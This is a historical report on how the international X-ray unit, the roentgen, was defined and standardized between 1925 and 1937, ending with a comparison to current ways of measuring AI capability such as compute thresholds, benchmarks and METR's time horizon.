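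Glasser and the British physicist Sidney Russ supported an ionization unit and described their chambers. Lucien Mallet, a French radiologist, proposed another radium-based unit, to be measured under the same conditions as Solomon's. Glasser and Holthusen wanted to keep the standard instrument separate from the meters that doctors used on patients. The chairman, Charles Phillips, eventually reminded everyone that they had already voted to leave the decision to an international committee.

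Accounts differ on who proposed that committee. According to the American report, reprinted in the National Bureau of Standards history, Béclère proposed it and the British radiologist Neville Finzi seconded him. The discussion printed in Britain lists Phillips as the proposer. Both accounts may be right, since the chairman would have put another member's motion to the vote. Béclère and Friedrich both supported the plan at the physics section's meeting on 3 July, so it had backing from France and Germany.

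Phillips thought that the committee would have to be large and representative, and that nobody could choose its members on the spot. The delegates instead named six British physicists to make the arrangements: Bragg as chairman, Frank Hopwood, Edwin Owen, Phillips, Alfred Porter and Russ. The resolution asked the British X-ray Units Committee to write to the physical and radiological societies of the main countries and invite them to nominate representatives.

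Gleßmer-Junike thinks it helped that the organizers came from a country with no direct part in the contest between the German and French units. They also had limited power over the result, because the national societies would choose the delegates. By May 1926 Sweden had its two delegates, the physicists Manne Siegbahn and Rolf Sievert.

### An interim unit for the United States

The Radiological Society of North America had set up its own standardization committee shortly before the London congress, under a resolution that required at least three physicists and three radiologists. The radiologists were Ernst, Chamberlain and Erskine, and the physicists were Glasser, Hunt, Wilhelm Stenström and Noah Dorsey. Erskine had severe radiation injuries, and Dorsey had given up measuring radium at the bureau in 1919 after it badly burned his fingers and hands.

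The committee did not expect an international decision before the Stockholm congress of 1928, and it did not want to wait. It set itself four tasks: define a unit, find out how doses in that unit varied with the quality of the rays, transfer the unit from a central laboratory to hospitals, and relate it to biological effects. These were close to Bragg's three tasks, but the Americans made the transfer to hospitals a separate task.

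On the committee's advice, the society told its members that, until there was an international unit, they should measure X-rays by ionization and state the intensity in electrostatic units. For quality they could use the effective wavelength, the average wavelength, the half-value layer or the absorption coefficient.

This was sensible interim advice on quantity, since most of the proposed ionization units already used one electrostatic unit per cubic centimetre of air. The advice on quality was weaker because the four measures were not interchangeable. Mutscheller, who had proposed the safety limit for X-ray workers, complained that a beam's effective wavelength changed with the thickness of the test filter, and preferred the average wavelength. Ernst replied that some members liked the half-value layer because it was simple, and promised to consider the question further.

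### Paying for a standard

The committee wanted the Bureau of Standards to realise the unit, but in 1924 Hunt was the only person in the bureau's X-ray laboratory, and he had very little equipment. Hospitals were already asking for help. That April, one in South Carolina wrote that its patients' skin reactions suggested its tubes' output varied by as much as 40%. The hospital had no way of telling when the equipment was working normally.

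In January 1926 the committee met at the bureau and estimated that the work would cost $60,000 to $70,000 in the first year. The money would pay for high-voltage machines, laboratory instruments, portable instruments for carrying the unit to hospitals, and staff.

Ernst took the request to Hoover, who sent him to General Lord, the director of the federal budget. In an unpublished autobiography, Ernst recalled that three secretaries in turn warned him that he had three minutes. Lord went on sorting his mail while Ernst talked, so Ernst dropped his watch on the table. He told Lord that they might both die of cancer, and that their chances of a cure would be better if hospitals measured the dose in a common unit. Lord asked whether other hospitals could accurately repeat a treatment given in Washington, and Ernst said they could not.

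Ernst wrote this many years later, and some of it must be wrong. He remembered telling Lord about the coming London congress, which had ended six months before. But a letter of 22 January 1926 confirms that the two men met and that Ernst came away encouraged.

Radiologists also wrote to their members of Congress. In June, the bureau's director, George Burgess, told Ernst in confidence that he was requesting $30,000, half or less of what the committee had asked for. The X-ray programme went ahead on that sum each year. Lauriston Taylor, who joined the bureau in July 1927, recalled that the bureau could not spend all the money in the first year.

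Taylor was 25 and had come to work under Hunt, but he found that Hunt was leaving that same week. This left Taylor in charge of the American government's X-ray measurements a year before Stockholm.

Before leaving, Hunt told the American committees that the bureau had accepted the electrostatic unit as the official national unit. He and his colleagues had written their own definition, but it differed from Behnken's only in a minor change to the temperature correction, so the United States had in effect adopted the German unit before the international committee met. The change to the correction may have anticipated the one that delegates made at Stockholm.

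### The committee at Stockholm

The second congress met in Stockholm from 23 to 27 July 1928, with 964 participants from 46 countries or regions. Siegbahn chaired the International X-Ray Unit Committee, and Owen and Holthusen were its honorary secretaries. The committee agreed on eight recommendations, and the *British Journal of Radiology* printed the committee's definition of the roentgen that year.

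How the members reached agreement is largely unknown. Taylor, then the committee's chairman, wrote in his 1958 history that it kept no formal minutes in its early years and treated its published reports as the record. He thought that about forty members attended in 1928, but wrote that the membership was not known.

Lindell lists 24 names from 14 countries, with no more than two from each, which fits the rule that a country could send one physicist and one radiologist. Behnken, Duane, Ernst and Solomon are on the list. It is plausible, but Lindell described his book as a personal account rather than source-critical research, and 24 is far short of forty. Some of the people in the room may have been guests, or the list may be incomplete. Taylor is not on it, although the committee's successor, the International Commission on Radiation Units and Measurements, counts him as a member from 1928.

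The commission's founding date is also uncertain. The commission (usually called the ICRU) says it was conceived in London in 1925 and officially founded in Stockholm in 1928. Taylor dated its founding to 1925 and treated the London discussion as its first meeting. One of the ICRU's own reports from the 1950s, in the archive of NIST, the successor to the Bureau of Standards, also gives 1925.

In 1925 the congress voted to create a committee and asked six British physicists to start organizing it, but no country had yet appointed a member. The committee itself is better dated to 1928, when delegates first met as a committee and issued recommendations. Even then it was hardly a permanent body, since the members had no plans to work between congresses and expected the next congress to revive it.

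### The definition, clause by clause

The committee defined the roentgen as the quantity of X-rays that frees one electrostatic unit of charge in one cubic centimetre of air at 0 °C and a pressure of 76 centimetres of mercury. It added conditions to exclude errors that physicists had found over the previous twenty years.

The first condition was that "the secondary electrons are fully utilised". This meant that the fast electrons X-rays free from the air must spend all their energy ionizing air. If they hit a wall first, the reading is too low. Villard's 1908 definition had no such condition.

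The measurement also had to avoid the wall effect, the extra ionization caused by electrons from the chamber's walls. This error can cancel the first. A small aluminium chamber loses electrons released in the air and gains others from the metal, so it might give the right reading at one hardness and a wrong one at every other. A definition with only one of these two conditions would still have allowed a serious error.

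Stating the volume, temperature and pressure of the air fixed its mass. Szilard's unit, the megamegaion, had left out the volume, and Krönig and Friedrich's unit, e, had left out the temperature and pressure.

The charge had to be measured "at saturation current", so that none was lost to recombination. Behnken's trouble with his compressed-air chamber shows how hard this was to check.

The committee named the unit after Röntgen and gave it a small r as its symbol. The French and German units both had a capital R, so the small letter distinguished the international unit in print, provided that authors and printers were careful. All three units still had the same name in speech. Gleßmer-Junike notes that some writers even used a small r for Solomon's unit, although Solomon himself wrote a capital.

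One part of the wording was awkward because, read literally, it required the ions to be inside the one cubic centimetre of air. An electron that uses up all its energy travels well beyond that volume and leaves most of its ions outside. In a free-air chamber this does not matter, because electrons from neighbouring air make up the loss. In 1937 the committee changed the definition to refer to the electrons that X-rays free from 0.001293 grams of air, and to count the ions those electrons produce anywhere in air. A cubic centimetre of air has this mass under the Stockholm conditions, so the unit stayed the same size, and the definition no longer needed a temperature or pressure.

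### From 18 °C to 0 °C

The German R referred to air at 18 °C, which is thinner than air at 0 °C, so it was the larger unit. The ratio is that of the absolute temperatures:

$$\frac{1\ \text{German R}}{1\ \text{r}} = \frac{273.2 + 18}{273.2} \approx 1.066.$$

A skin dose of 600 German R became 640 r in the new unit. A doctor who overlooked the change and gave 600 r would have given about 6% too little. One who read 600 r in a new article and gave 600 German R would have given 6.6% too much. Both errors were small compared with the nearly fourfold differences between German clinics' skin doses.

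The change also made it more important to correct for temperature. Suppose a clinic at 20 °C and normal pressure used a chamber of exactly one cubic centimetre and counted each electrostatic unit of charge as one unit of X-rays. Its readings would have been 0.7% too low in German R, which nobody would have noticed, but almost 7% too low in the new unit.

No surviving account explains why the committee chose 0 °C. The simplest explanation is that physicists already used it as their standard temperature for gases, although the German choice was closer to ordinary room temperature.

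### What the definition left out

The committee's definition stated what a measurement had to achieve but did not specify the chamber's dimensions, materials or voltage, and it did not make any laboratory's instrument the world standard. This followed Bragg's distinction between unit and standard, and it left laboratories free to improve their equipment. But the definition gave no procedure for finding out which of two national laboratories was wrong if they disagreed.

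The definition also left out hardness. In a separate recommendation, the committee called a dose incomplete unless the doctor also stated the quality of the rays. According to Lindell, the members knew that quality was not well defined. They accepted either the peak voltage together with the filter and the type of high-voltage source or, for practical purposes, the half-value layer in copper or aluminium. Béclère had asked for both quantity and quality. Doctors now had an exact unit for quantity but could describe quality only roughly.

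The definition covered only X-rays. Gamma rays from radium release electrons that can travel several metres through air, so a free-air chamber for gamma rays would have to be enormous. The committee extended the roentgen to gamma rays in 1937, but doctors were already using it for them. Wintz, for example, was giving skin doses of radium in roentgens in 1931.

The roentgen's largest omission was the energy absorbed in the patient. A roentgen describes what X-rays do to air at one point, and Lindell compares it to a temperature. Like temperatures, readings at different places can't be added together, so someone who receives 1 r on a hand and 1 r on a foot has not received 2 r. Giving 600 r to a field 10 centimetres square puts about four times as much energy into the patient as giving 600 r to a field 5 centimetres square.

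Physicists already had part of the method for getting from ionization to absorbed energy. In 1912 Bragg had argued that a small enough cavity inside an irradiated solid does not disturb the electrons crossing it, so the gas in the cavity can be used to study what is happening in the solid. The British physicist Harold Gray worked out the relation independently from 1929:

$$E = J\,W\,\rho,$$

where $E$ is the energy absorbed in each unit of volume of the solid, $J$ is the number of ion pairs in the same volume of gas, $W$ is the average energy needed to make a pair, and $\rho$ is the ratio of the energy an electron loses in the solid to the energy it loses over the same distance in the gas. Gray later wrote that the Stockholm congress had recognized Bragg's work as a rational basis for measuring X-ray energy by ionization. The ICRU did not adopt a unit of absorbed energy until 1953, when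 it introduced the rad, equal to 0.01 gray. The rad gave physicists the measure that Béclère had said they were looking for. As he had also predicted, it did not tell doctors how living cells would react.

The committee did not make clear what physical quantity the roentgen measured. Behnken's definition had referred to an amount of X-ray energy. The Stockholm definition changed this to a "quantity of X-radiation", without further explanation. Dropping "energy" was wise because air absorbs different fractions of hard and soft beams, so beams that measure the same in roentgens can carry different energies. But people went on to call the roentgen a unit of dose, quantity or intensity as they pleased. Taylor, who in 1958 still described it as a unit of "X-ray intensity", conceded that the early definition described a device more than a physical quantity. The committee regarded its recommendations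 as provisional because methods of measurement were changing quickly.

### Why the German wording prevailed

Holthusen later stressed that the international definition was almost the same as the German one of 1924. He was German and a secretary of the committee, so he was not neutral, but the texts support him. An English version of the definition that Behnken presented in London requires the X-rays to produce "such a degree of conductivity" in a cubic centimetre of "atmospheric air". Both phrases reappear in the Stockholm text, so it is very unlikely that the two definitions were worded independently.

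Germany had an advantage because it had defined its unit first. By 1928 its radiologists had used the unit for four years, and its national laboratory was calibrating meters in it. The German definition was also the most complete version of an idea that several countries shared, so most delegates could accept Behnken's conditions without giving up their own approach, whereas a radium unit would have required them to start again.

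Personal connections probably also helped, because many of the people who had to agree already knew one another's methods. Hunt had studied under Duane, Glasser under Friedrich, and Stenström under Siegbahn, who chaired the committee at Stockholm.

The size of the committee may also have favoured using an existing definition. Taylor recalled that about three-quarters of the early members were primarily radiologists, that eight or ten people usually did the work, and that the meetings involved "an enormous amount of useless discussion". Such a group, with only a few days to meet, was unlikely to write a good physical definition from scratch and could much more easily amend one that a national laboratory had already tested.

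Solomon was at Stockholm and appears on Lindell's list of the committee, but no known account records whether he defended the French R, asked for changes or voted for the new unit. The congress also appointed him to its new committee on radiation protection. He evidently came to accept the roentgen, because in 1934 he became the first chairman of the unit committee's executive subcommittee, and under that year's recommendations, doctors were to measure dose in roentgens.

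## Whether measurements agreed after 1928

The Stockholm definition of the roentgen specified no apparatus, so two laboratories could both follow it and still get different readings from the same beam. To check whether their readings agreed, they had to measure a beam together or pass an instrument from one to the other. Britain and the United States first had to build standards. Mould (2016), in *Time-Line of the Evolution to the End of the 20th Century*, dates the free-air chamber at Britain's National Physical Laboratory to 1928–1930. Taylor built his first free-air chamber at the Bureau of Standards in 1928.

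### Behnken's thimble chamber

Behnken, who had built the German standard, made the first comparison by carrying a small thimble chamber and an electrometer to the United States. He planned to check them against Duane's chamber at Harvard, Glasser's in Cleveland and whatever equipment the Bureau of Standards had, and then report to the Radiological Society of North America.

Taylor's 1958 history dates this comparison to 1928, but his later account in the National Bureau of Standards history puts the visit in the autumn of 1927. The 1927 date is more likely. Portmann wrote that several laboratories had compared their results before Stockholm, and that their agreement led the congress to accept the ionization method. He was probably referring to Behnken's tour.

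The bureau could not take part. Its only chamber was a brass box of Duane's type, and Taylor's tests showed that the plates were too close together and too near the grounded walls. He put the resulting uncertainty at 25%. Duane became rather hostile to the bureau's programme when he learned that the bureau would not adopt his design.

Portmann reported that the other laboratories agreed "within very narrow limits of experimental error", but he gave no figures, and neither did Taylor. Behnken repaired the faulty American apparatus that had given different skin doses, probably on this same trip.

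The agreement was weak evidence that anyone's roentgen was correct, because Duane's chamber and the German compressed-air standard both still read too low by similar amounts.

### Taylor's tour of 1931

A thimble chamber could also change its sensitivity on the journey without anyone noticing. In 1931 Taylor therefore took a complete primary standard, the small free-air chamber with guard wires, to Europe. It travelled by ship and train with its own voltage supply, electrometer and tripods, about 140 kilograms in all. He planned to spend three weeks in each of three countries.

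At Teddington, near London, he worked with Walter Binks of the National Physical Laboratory. Their chambers agreed closely on the first day, at about 100,000 volts. The next day they compared the parts of the two systems separately and found that they disagreed, so some errors must have cancelled out.

The largest error was in the area of the hole that admitted the beam to the British chamber. Both chambers had holes about 8 millimetres across, so an error of 0.04 millimetres in the diameter would change the result by 1%. The American hole was polished and slightly tapered to follow the spreading beam, while the British one was simply drilled in lead. After Taylor and Binks corrected the area and several smaller errors, the two standards agreed to about 1%.

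In Berlin, Taylor found that Behnken had replaced the compressed-air chamber with a large cylinder at ordinary pressure. He thought Behnken must have discovered that the old chamber was losing ions, though Behnken did not mention it. Measurements from the new chamber and Taylor's differed by just over half a per cent, less than the uncertainty of either.

This was stronger evidence than the agreement of 1927, because the two men also measured the current differently, by methods unlikely to share an error. Taylor balanced the current using a capacitor and a known voltage, while Behnken balanced it against the current from a second chamber, in which uranium oxide ionized the air at a known rate.

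Solomon had no laboratory beam in Paris, so his hospital took one of its treatment machines out of use. The rays came out at an angle, so Taylor had to mount his chamber on a track sloping at 40 degrees. He and Solomon exposed their chambers side by side and read them at the same time.

| Place | Standard compared with Taylor's | Highest voltage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teddington | Free-air chamber | 143,000 | About 1% apart after corrections |
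| Berlin | Large cylindrical chamber | 180,000 | Just over 0.5% apart |
| Paris | Solomon's thimble chamber | 190,000 | Readings in a ratio of about 2.2 |

The Paris chamber measured in French R, so the comparison could give only a conversion rate. The published rate of 2.25 French R to one German R implies about 2.11 French R to one international roentgen, 4% below the rate Taylor measured. Solomon then announced that he would adopt the free-air chamber as his fundamental standard, and the bureau later sent him a copy of Taylor's. This ended the French R as a rival standard three years after Stockholm.

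### An error the tour could not find

Taylor was so pleased with the results that he proposed his chamber as the international standard. He soon withdrew the proposal, which he later called premature.

Nobody in 1931 knew that his chamber was slightly too small for the hardest rays. It was accurate up to about 160,000 volts but read low above that, by about 2% at 200,000. The comparison at Teddington could not have revealed this because the British machine stopped at 143,000 volts. Comparing the chamber with Solomon's copy would not have revealed it either, because the copy had the same fault.

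The British and American laboratories did not compare their free-air chambers again for 22 years. In 1950 G. E. Roth, of New Zealand's national laboratory, carried a commercial meter around several laboratories, using radium to check that it had not changed. He found differences of up to 10% between laboratories, and a difference of about 3% between the British and American standards. The bureau did not take his figures too seriously, but J. W. Boag found similar discrepancies in early 1953.

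These results led L. A. W. Kemp, in England, to work out how large a standard chamber had to be. He concluded that both national chambers should read a few per cent low with hard rays. Harold Wyckoff, who had taken over the bureau's X-ray measurements, built a larger chamber and confirmed that the American chamber did read low. He took the new chamber to Teddington in 1953, and after corrections the two laboratories agreed again.

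Later checks were more frequent and showed closer agreement. Wyckoff and six colleagues sent a pair of small chambers to the national laboratories of France, Germany, Britain and the United States. They reported in *Intercomparison of National Roentgen and Gamma Ray Exposure-Dose Standards* (1963) that the four standards agreed to about 0.5%.

The national standards agreed to within a few per cent soon after 1928, whereas skin doses at German clinics in 1924 had differed by a factor of nearly four. Some of this agreement could still be lost when a laboratory calibrated a clinic's meter. The laboratory measured a beam with its free-air chamber, then put the clinic's thimble chamber in the same place, beside the free-air chamber, or at another distance with an inverse-square correction.

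If lead screens restricted the beam too tightly, the beam was stronger in the middle than at the edges, and the thimble chamber received a different average intensity than the standard did. The inverse-square correction could also be wrong by several per cent, because it holds only if the source is very small compared with the distances involved. Taylor warned of much larger errors if someone calibrated the beam in one direction from the target and used the meter in another, which he said happened often in clinics.

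### The recommendations of 1931 and 1934

Taylor reported his results to the third congress, in Paris, where the units committee left the definition of the roentgen unchanged. The committee asked the national laboratories to agree on the general characteristics of their primary standards and on the range of X-ray hardness over which each could be used. The four laboratories in the comparison also agreed on general principles for calibrating thimble chambers against free-air measurements.

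The committee created a seven-member subcommittee to work on the experimental side of the standard and report every year. Its members included Taylor, Solomon, Friedrich, Owen and Sievert. The subcommittee was to study how to check that a meter had stayed constant, how X-ray and gamma-ray doses were related, and what unit to use for the intensity of gamma rays.

Portmann had wanted the congress to go further and name an official preferred design of chamber. Earlier that year he had written that "some physicists and many clinicians" doubted the roentgen's accuracy, and he wanted an official design to reassure them. He dismissed the critics as quibbling over details that experienced investigators had long understood. But he also praised the Stockholm committee for not specifying a design. Later history supports the committee's choice, because if Taylor's chamber had become the official design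 in 1931, every country would have copied its error.

At Zurich in 1934, the committee said that doctors should record the dose of a treatment in roentgens and the rate in roentgens per minute. They should also record the total time, the intervals between sessions, the material and thickness of the filter, the distance from target to skin, and the number and size of the fields.

One rule required doctors to distinguish the "air dose", which excluded scatter, from the "effective dose", which included it. Confusion over scatter had led doctors to underdose their patients.

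Another rule improved the description of hardness. For most practical purposes doctors were to give two half-value layers, the second being the further thickness that halves the beam again. Suppose half of a beam has an absorption coefficient of 6 per centimetre in aluminium and the other half 3. The intensity after a thickness $x$ is then

$$\frac{I}{I_0} = \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-6x} + \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-3x}.$$

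The beam's intensity falls to a half after 1.60 millimetres of absorber and to a quarter after 3.35, so the second half-value layer is 1.75 millimetres. In a uniform beam both layers would be 1.60 millimetres, so the difference between them shows how mixed the beam is.

The committee also recommended that doctors have their meters calibrated periodically by a recognized laboratory, over the range of hardness they used, and check them with radium in between. These recommendations covered most of the known ways two clinics could report the same dose but treat patients differently, though the committee could not enforce them.

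The rules nearly failed for political reasons. American radiologists had sent their proposals to the other countries in advance. According to an American report of the meeting, reprinted in the National Bureau of Standards history, a preliminary group under Owen approved the proposals unanimously, but Owen then attacked them before the executive subcommittee. The main dispute was over a new wording for the roentgen. The Americans withdrew that wording, and the other proposals passed "through sheer exhaustion".

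### Skin and pastilles in the new unit

Although laboratories' measurements agreed, published doses for reddening skin still ranged from about 300 r for unfiltered rays to between 550 and 700 r for filtered ones.

Faulty readings may explain part of this gap, since thimble chambers read low in soft beams. The one Day later tested showed only about two-thirds of the true exposure in an unfiltered beam at 100,000 volts, so a reading of 300 r would have meant about 450. Day's tube let out more soft rays than an ordinary glass one, so the usual error was probably smaller. Doctors also still disagreed about how red the skin should become, how large a field to treat and whether to include scatter.

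In the early 1930s the Bureau of Standards tried to settle the question by comparing skin reddening under standardized conditions, using equipment on loan from manufacturers. Its staff had nearly finished the preliminary measurements by April 1933, when two of the firms took their equipment back because of the Depression. The bureau postponed the work until it could buy its own.

Doctors also needed a value in roentgens for the colour pastille, because they had decades of results recorded as tint B. The hair-loss dose of 3.9 gray, which Kemerink and colleagues take from Kaye and Binks's 1929 evaluation, is equivalent to about 445 r. Researchers were still evaluating the pastille in 1936. No single figure could be right for every beam, because the pastille's response depended on the beam's hardness.

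The figures for skin and pastille were also hard to reconcile. Sabouraud had chosen tint B as a dose that removed hair without reddening the scalp. If tint B was 445 r, unfiltered rays apparently reddened skin at 300 r, two-thirds of a dose that was not supposed to redden it. Either the 300 r was an underestimate or the two groups of doctors were looking for different degrees of redness. Expressing both doses in roentgens made this conflict visible, which it had not been when the pastille dose was read as a colour on a card.

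### Recovering doses from old records

A dose reported in roentgens is still usable because one multiplication converts it to gray. Kemerink and colleagues collected 114 skin doses for X-ray pictures of the pelvic region published after 1927, and put their uncertainty at about 20%. For earlier pictures, they had to reconstruct the dose from the machine's settings, which they did for 53 exposures with an uncertainty of about 40 to 60%.

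They first worked out the voltage. If an author had given a spark gap, they converted it using several published tables and averaged the results. If he had given a Benoist number, they converted that into a spark gap first. They then used a modern computer program to calculate the output of a tube at that voltage, and corrected the result for the old equipment.

An exposure that H. Béclère published in 1910 shows how the steps fit together. It used 110,000 volts and 7 milliamperes for 20 seconds, or 140 milliampere-seconds, with the skin 29 centimetres from the source. For a steady voltage, the program gives 0.337 milligray per milliampere-second at one metre. The skin dose in milligray was therefore

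$$140 \times 0.337 \times \frac{1}{0.29^2} \times 0.69 \times 1.054 \times 1.17 \approx 477.$$

The fraction corrects for distance. The next three factors allow for an induction coil's pulsed voltage, the platinum target and scatter from the patient's body. The resulting dose for a single picture is about an eighth of the hair-loss dose.

Authors before 1900 rarely gave enough electrical information to calculate a tube's power, so for six exposures from those years, Kemerink and colleagues estimated it from descriptions of the target glowing. They assumed the target was at 750 °C and calculated the power needed to keep it that hot. The exposures lasted 10 to 50 minutes, and the estimated doses ranged from 160 to 870 milligray. For one exposure, changing the assumed temperature by 100 °C, combined with the other likely errors, would lower the estimate by half or raise it by two-thirds. They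 called these results rather speculative.

Colour meters helped very little. Doctors had used them mainly for treatment, and Kemerink and colleagues found only three readings for X-ray pictures.

They found that the average skin dose fell by a factor of about 400 between 1896 and 2018, to roughly one milligray. At a steady rate, that means halving about every 14 years. An error of 60% in the early doses is small compared with this fall. A more serious concern is that authors who published their doses may have been more careful than average, in which case the typical patient received a higher dose than those published. The early records also include severe burns from doses above 18 gray, far outside the usual range.

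The roentgen also helped in reconstructing early doses, because Kemerink and colleagues could check their method against doses that later authors had measured with ionization chambers.

### Gamma rays and the definition of 1937

By the mid-1930s, new machines were producing X-rays at up to a million volts. The electrons these rays release travel so far that Taylor calculated an ordinary free-air chamber would have to be a cube about 12 feet on a side. The Stockholm wording was also becoming hard to apply because, as Taylor pointed out in a note of October 1936, the number of ions these rays produce in a cubic centimetre of air depends on the width of the beam. In a narrow beam, many electrons leave that volume and none arrive from the sides to replace them.

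Poroikov (1935), in *Recherches dans le domaine de la roentgenometrie*, had raised a related objection from the Soviet institute of metrology, where he and a colleague were reproducing the roentgen with a cylindrical chamber. The Stockholm text did not say clearly which volume of air the measured charge belonged to, or whether "quantity of X-radiation" meant the energy arriving or the energy absorbed. Poroikov argued that the term could only mean the energy absorbed in air, because experiments since 1926 had found that the energy needed to make a pair of ions was the same at every hardness.

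He proposed to define the roentgen as a density of absorbed energy, though still in terms of the charge that energy freed. This was clearer in principle, but nobody yet knew precisely how to convert charge to energy. The values he listed from 1927 onwards ran from 28 to 42.5 electronvolts per ion pair, so two physicists could have converted the same number of roentgens into energies that differed by about 50%.

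At Chicago in 1937, the committee extended the unit to gamma rays and clarified that its definition covered all the ions produced by electrons freed from a fixed mass of air, including ions formed outside that mass. But the committee also called the roentgen a unit of "quantity or dose", which Taylor later regretted because the roentgen measured neither in the usual sense of those words.

Taylor described the new text that October as "a last minute effort to unscramble the present confusion". Charles Lauritsen, a Californian physicist who had built one of the first million-volt X-ray tubes, had just proposed making the roentgen a unit of dose at a point in the patient and adding a new unit, the duane, to describe the radiation itself. G. C. Laurence, another member of the American committee, replied that giving an existing unit's name to something else would be a mistake. He had a good case,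 since radiologists had only recently stopped using two different units called R.

Measurements of gamma rays agreed less closely than those of X-rays. In 1938, five laboratories reported exposure rates one centimetre from a milligram of radium ranging from 7.9 to 8.6 roentgens an hour, a spread of about 9%. Binks obtained 7.9 with a free-air chamber about ten feet across, while the Bureau of Standards obtained 8.16 with a much smaller chamber of compressed air.

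The roentgen still measured only the ionization that X-rays and gamma rays produce in air, so physicists could not use it for neutrons or beta rays, and it worked poorly for very energetic X-rays. The rad, introduced in 1953, avoided these limits by measuring the energy that any material absorbs from any ionizing radiation.

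## Measuring AI capability without an agreed unit

Governments and AI companies need to know how capable an AI system is so that they can decide what precautions it requires, but they have no agreed unit for capability. They rely instead on four kinds of measure: the amount of computation used to train a system, its scores on tests, the length of the tasks it can complete, and how well it predicts text.

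Elija Perrier's *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares AI evaluation with physics, psychology and statistics, and concludes that it still lacks the foundations those fields have built. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) is more hopeful, arguing that many units came from consensus and that researchers could build scales for cognitive abilities in the same way. The roentgen fits that description only in part, because the charge a beam frees in air has to be measured and, unlike the zero point of the Celsius scale, cannot be set by agreement.

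The essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* compares AI with the chemicals and radiation that US agencies regulate. Until the late 1960s, those agencies focused on poisoning that appears within days or weeks. The more detailed comparison with early X-ray meters is this report's own.

### Training compute

Chatbots run on language models, which are networks with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first train a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. For a standard design it is roughly

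$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. Each token costs about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, and imposes extra safety duties for such models. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, sets the threshold at $10^{26}$ and includes later rounds of training. The model in the example falls just under the European threshold but would exceed it with 120 billion parameters.

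Developers can also calculate compute from their hardware. Ten thousand chips, each capable of $10^{15}$ operations a second, perform about $3.1 \times 10^{25}$ operations in 90 days if they run at 40% of full speed. At 30% the total is $2.3 \times 10^{25}$.

Limiting AI models by compute resembles dosing X-rays from the machine's settings. A regulator can apply the limit before anyone has tested the model, just as a doctor could multiply current by time without a meter. The two methods also share a weakness, because the result depends on how efficiently the equipment turns input into output, as it did with the interrupters on induction coils. In AI, that efficiency also keeps improving. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability, a model just under the limit is as capable as one that would previously have needed about twice the limit.

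A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objected to relying on compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A compute threshold is still useful for deciding which models to examine, as long as regulators revise it and don't treat it as a measure of danger.

### Benchmarks and composite indexes

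A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The score is usually a percentage, which is easy to compute but soon becomes uninformative as several models approach the maximum. Models may also have seen the tasks during training. According to the software company Tessl, OpenAI gave both reasons for moving away from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults for models to repair.

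Even when a model passes the benchmark's tests honestly, its code may not be good enough to use. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, compared the benchmark's automatic marking with the judgement of the people who maintain the software. Its *Notes* report that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests. At that rate, a model that passed 80% of the tasks might have produced usable repairs for only about 40% of them.

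A composite index combines many benchmarks into one number. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis released the fifth version of its Intelligence Index in October 2026. When such an index changes its tests or their weights, the same score may mean different things in the old and new versions. Schwarz caused the same confusion in 1912 when he redefined the Kalom and kept the name.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses a statistical model for its Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates a capability $C_m$ for each model, and a difficulty $D_b$ and steepness $\alpha_b$ for each benchmark, so that the predicted score is

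$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Two models can therefore be placed on the same scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as results from enough other models link those benchmarks.

The formula does not determine where zero lies or how large a point is. For example, adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes no predicted score. Epoch fixed both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as a thermometer maker marks two fixed temperatures. One point is therefore a twentieth of the gap between those two models.

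Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, which gives OpenAI's o3 model a score of 149. Epoch AI gives it 147.06, with an uncertainty range of 145.34 to 148.51. The difference is about two points, or six weeks of progress at Epoch's long-run rate of 16.6 points a year. The two scores agree well by the standards of the X-ray clinics that Grebe and Martius surveyed, although Anthropic's lies outside Epoch's range.

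The overall score can also be a poor guide to a particular use. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports an overall score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The order reverses on software alone, where Astra scores 164 and Fable 167. A company choosing a model for programming by overall score would have picked Astra, which scored lower on software.

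A top score also doesn't establish that a model is good enough for a job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon expresses capability in minutes of human work. METR collects software tasks, has skilled people attempt them, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results. If $t$ is the time a person needs, the model's chance of success is

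$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}},$$

where $b$ is the steepness of the curve and $h$ is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself works.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes. David Rein of METR explained this figure in episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026). People can picture a task of that length more easily than they can interpret 150 points on an index. Wintz valued the unit skin dose for much the same reason.

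The choice of a 50% success rate greatly affects the measured horizon. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's results for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those figures imply that $b$ is about 0.81, which would mean GPT-5 completes about 26% of eight-hour tasks. So a model with a two-hour horizon fails at many shorter tasks and succeeds at some much longer ones.

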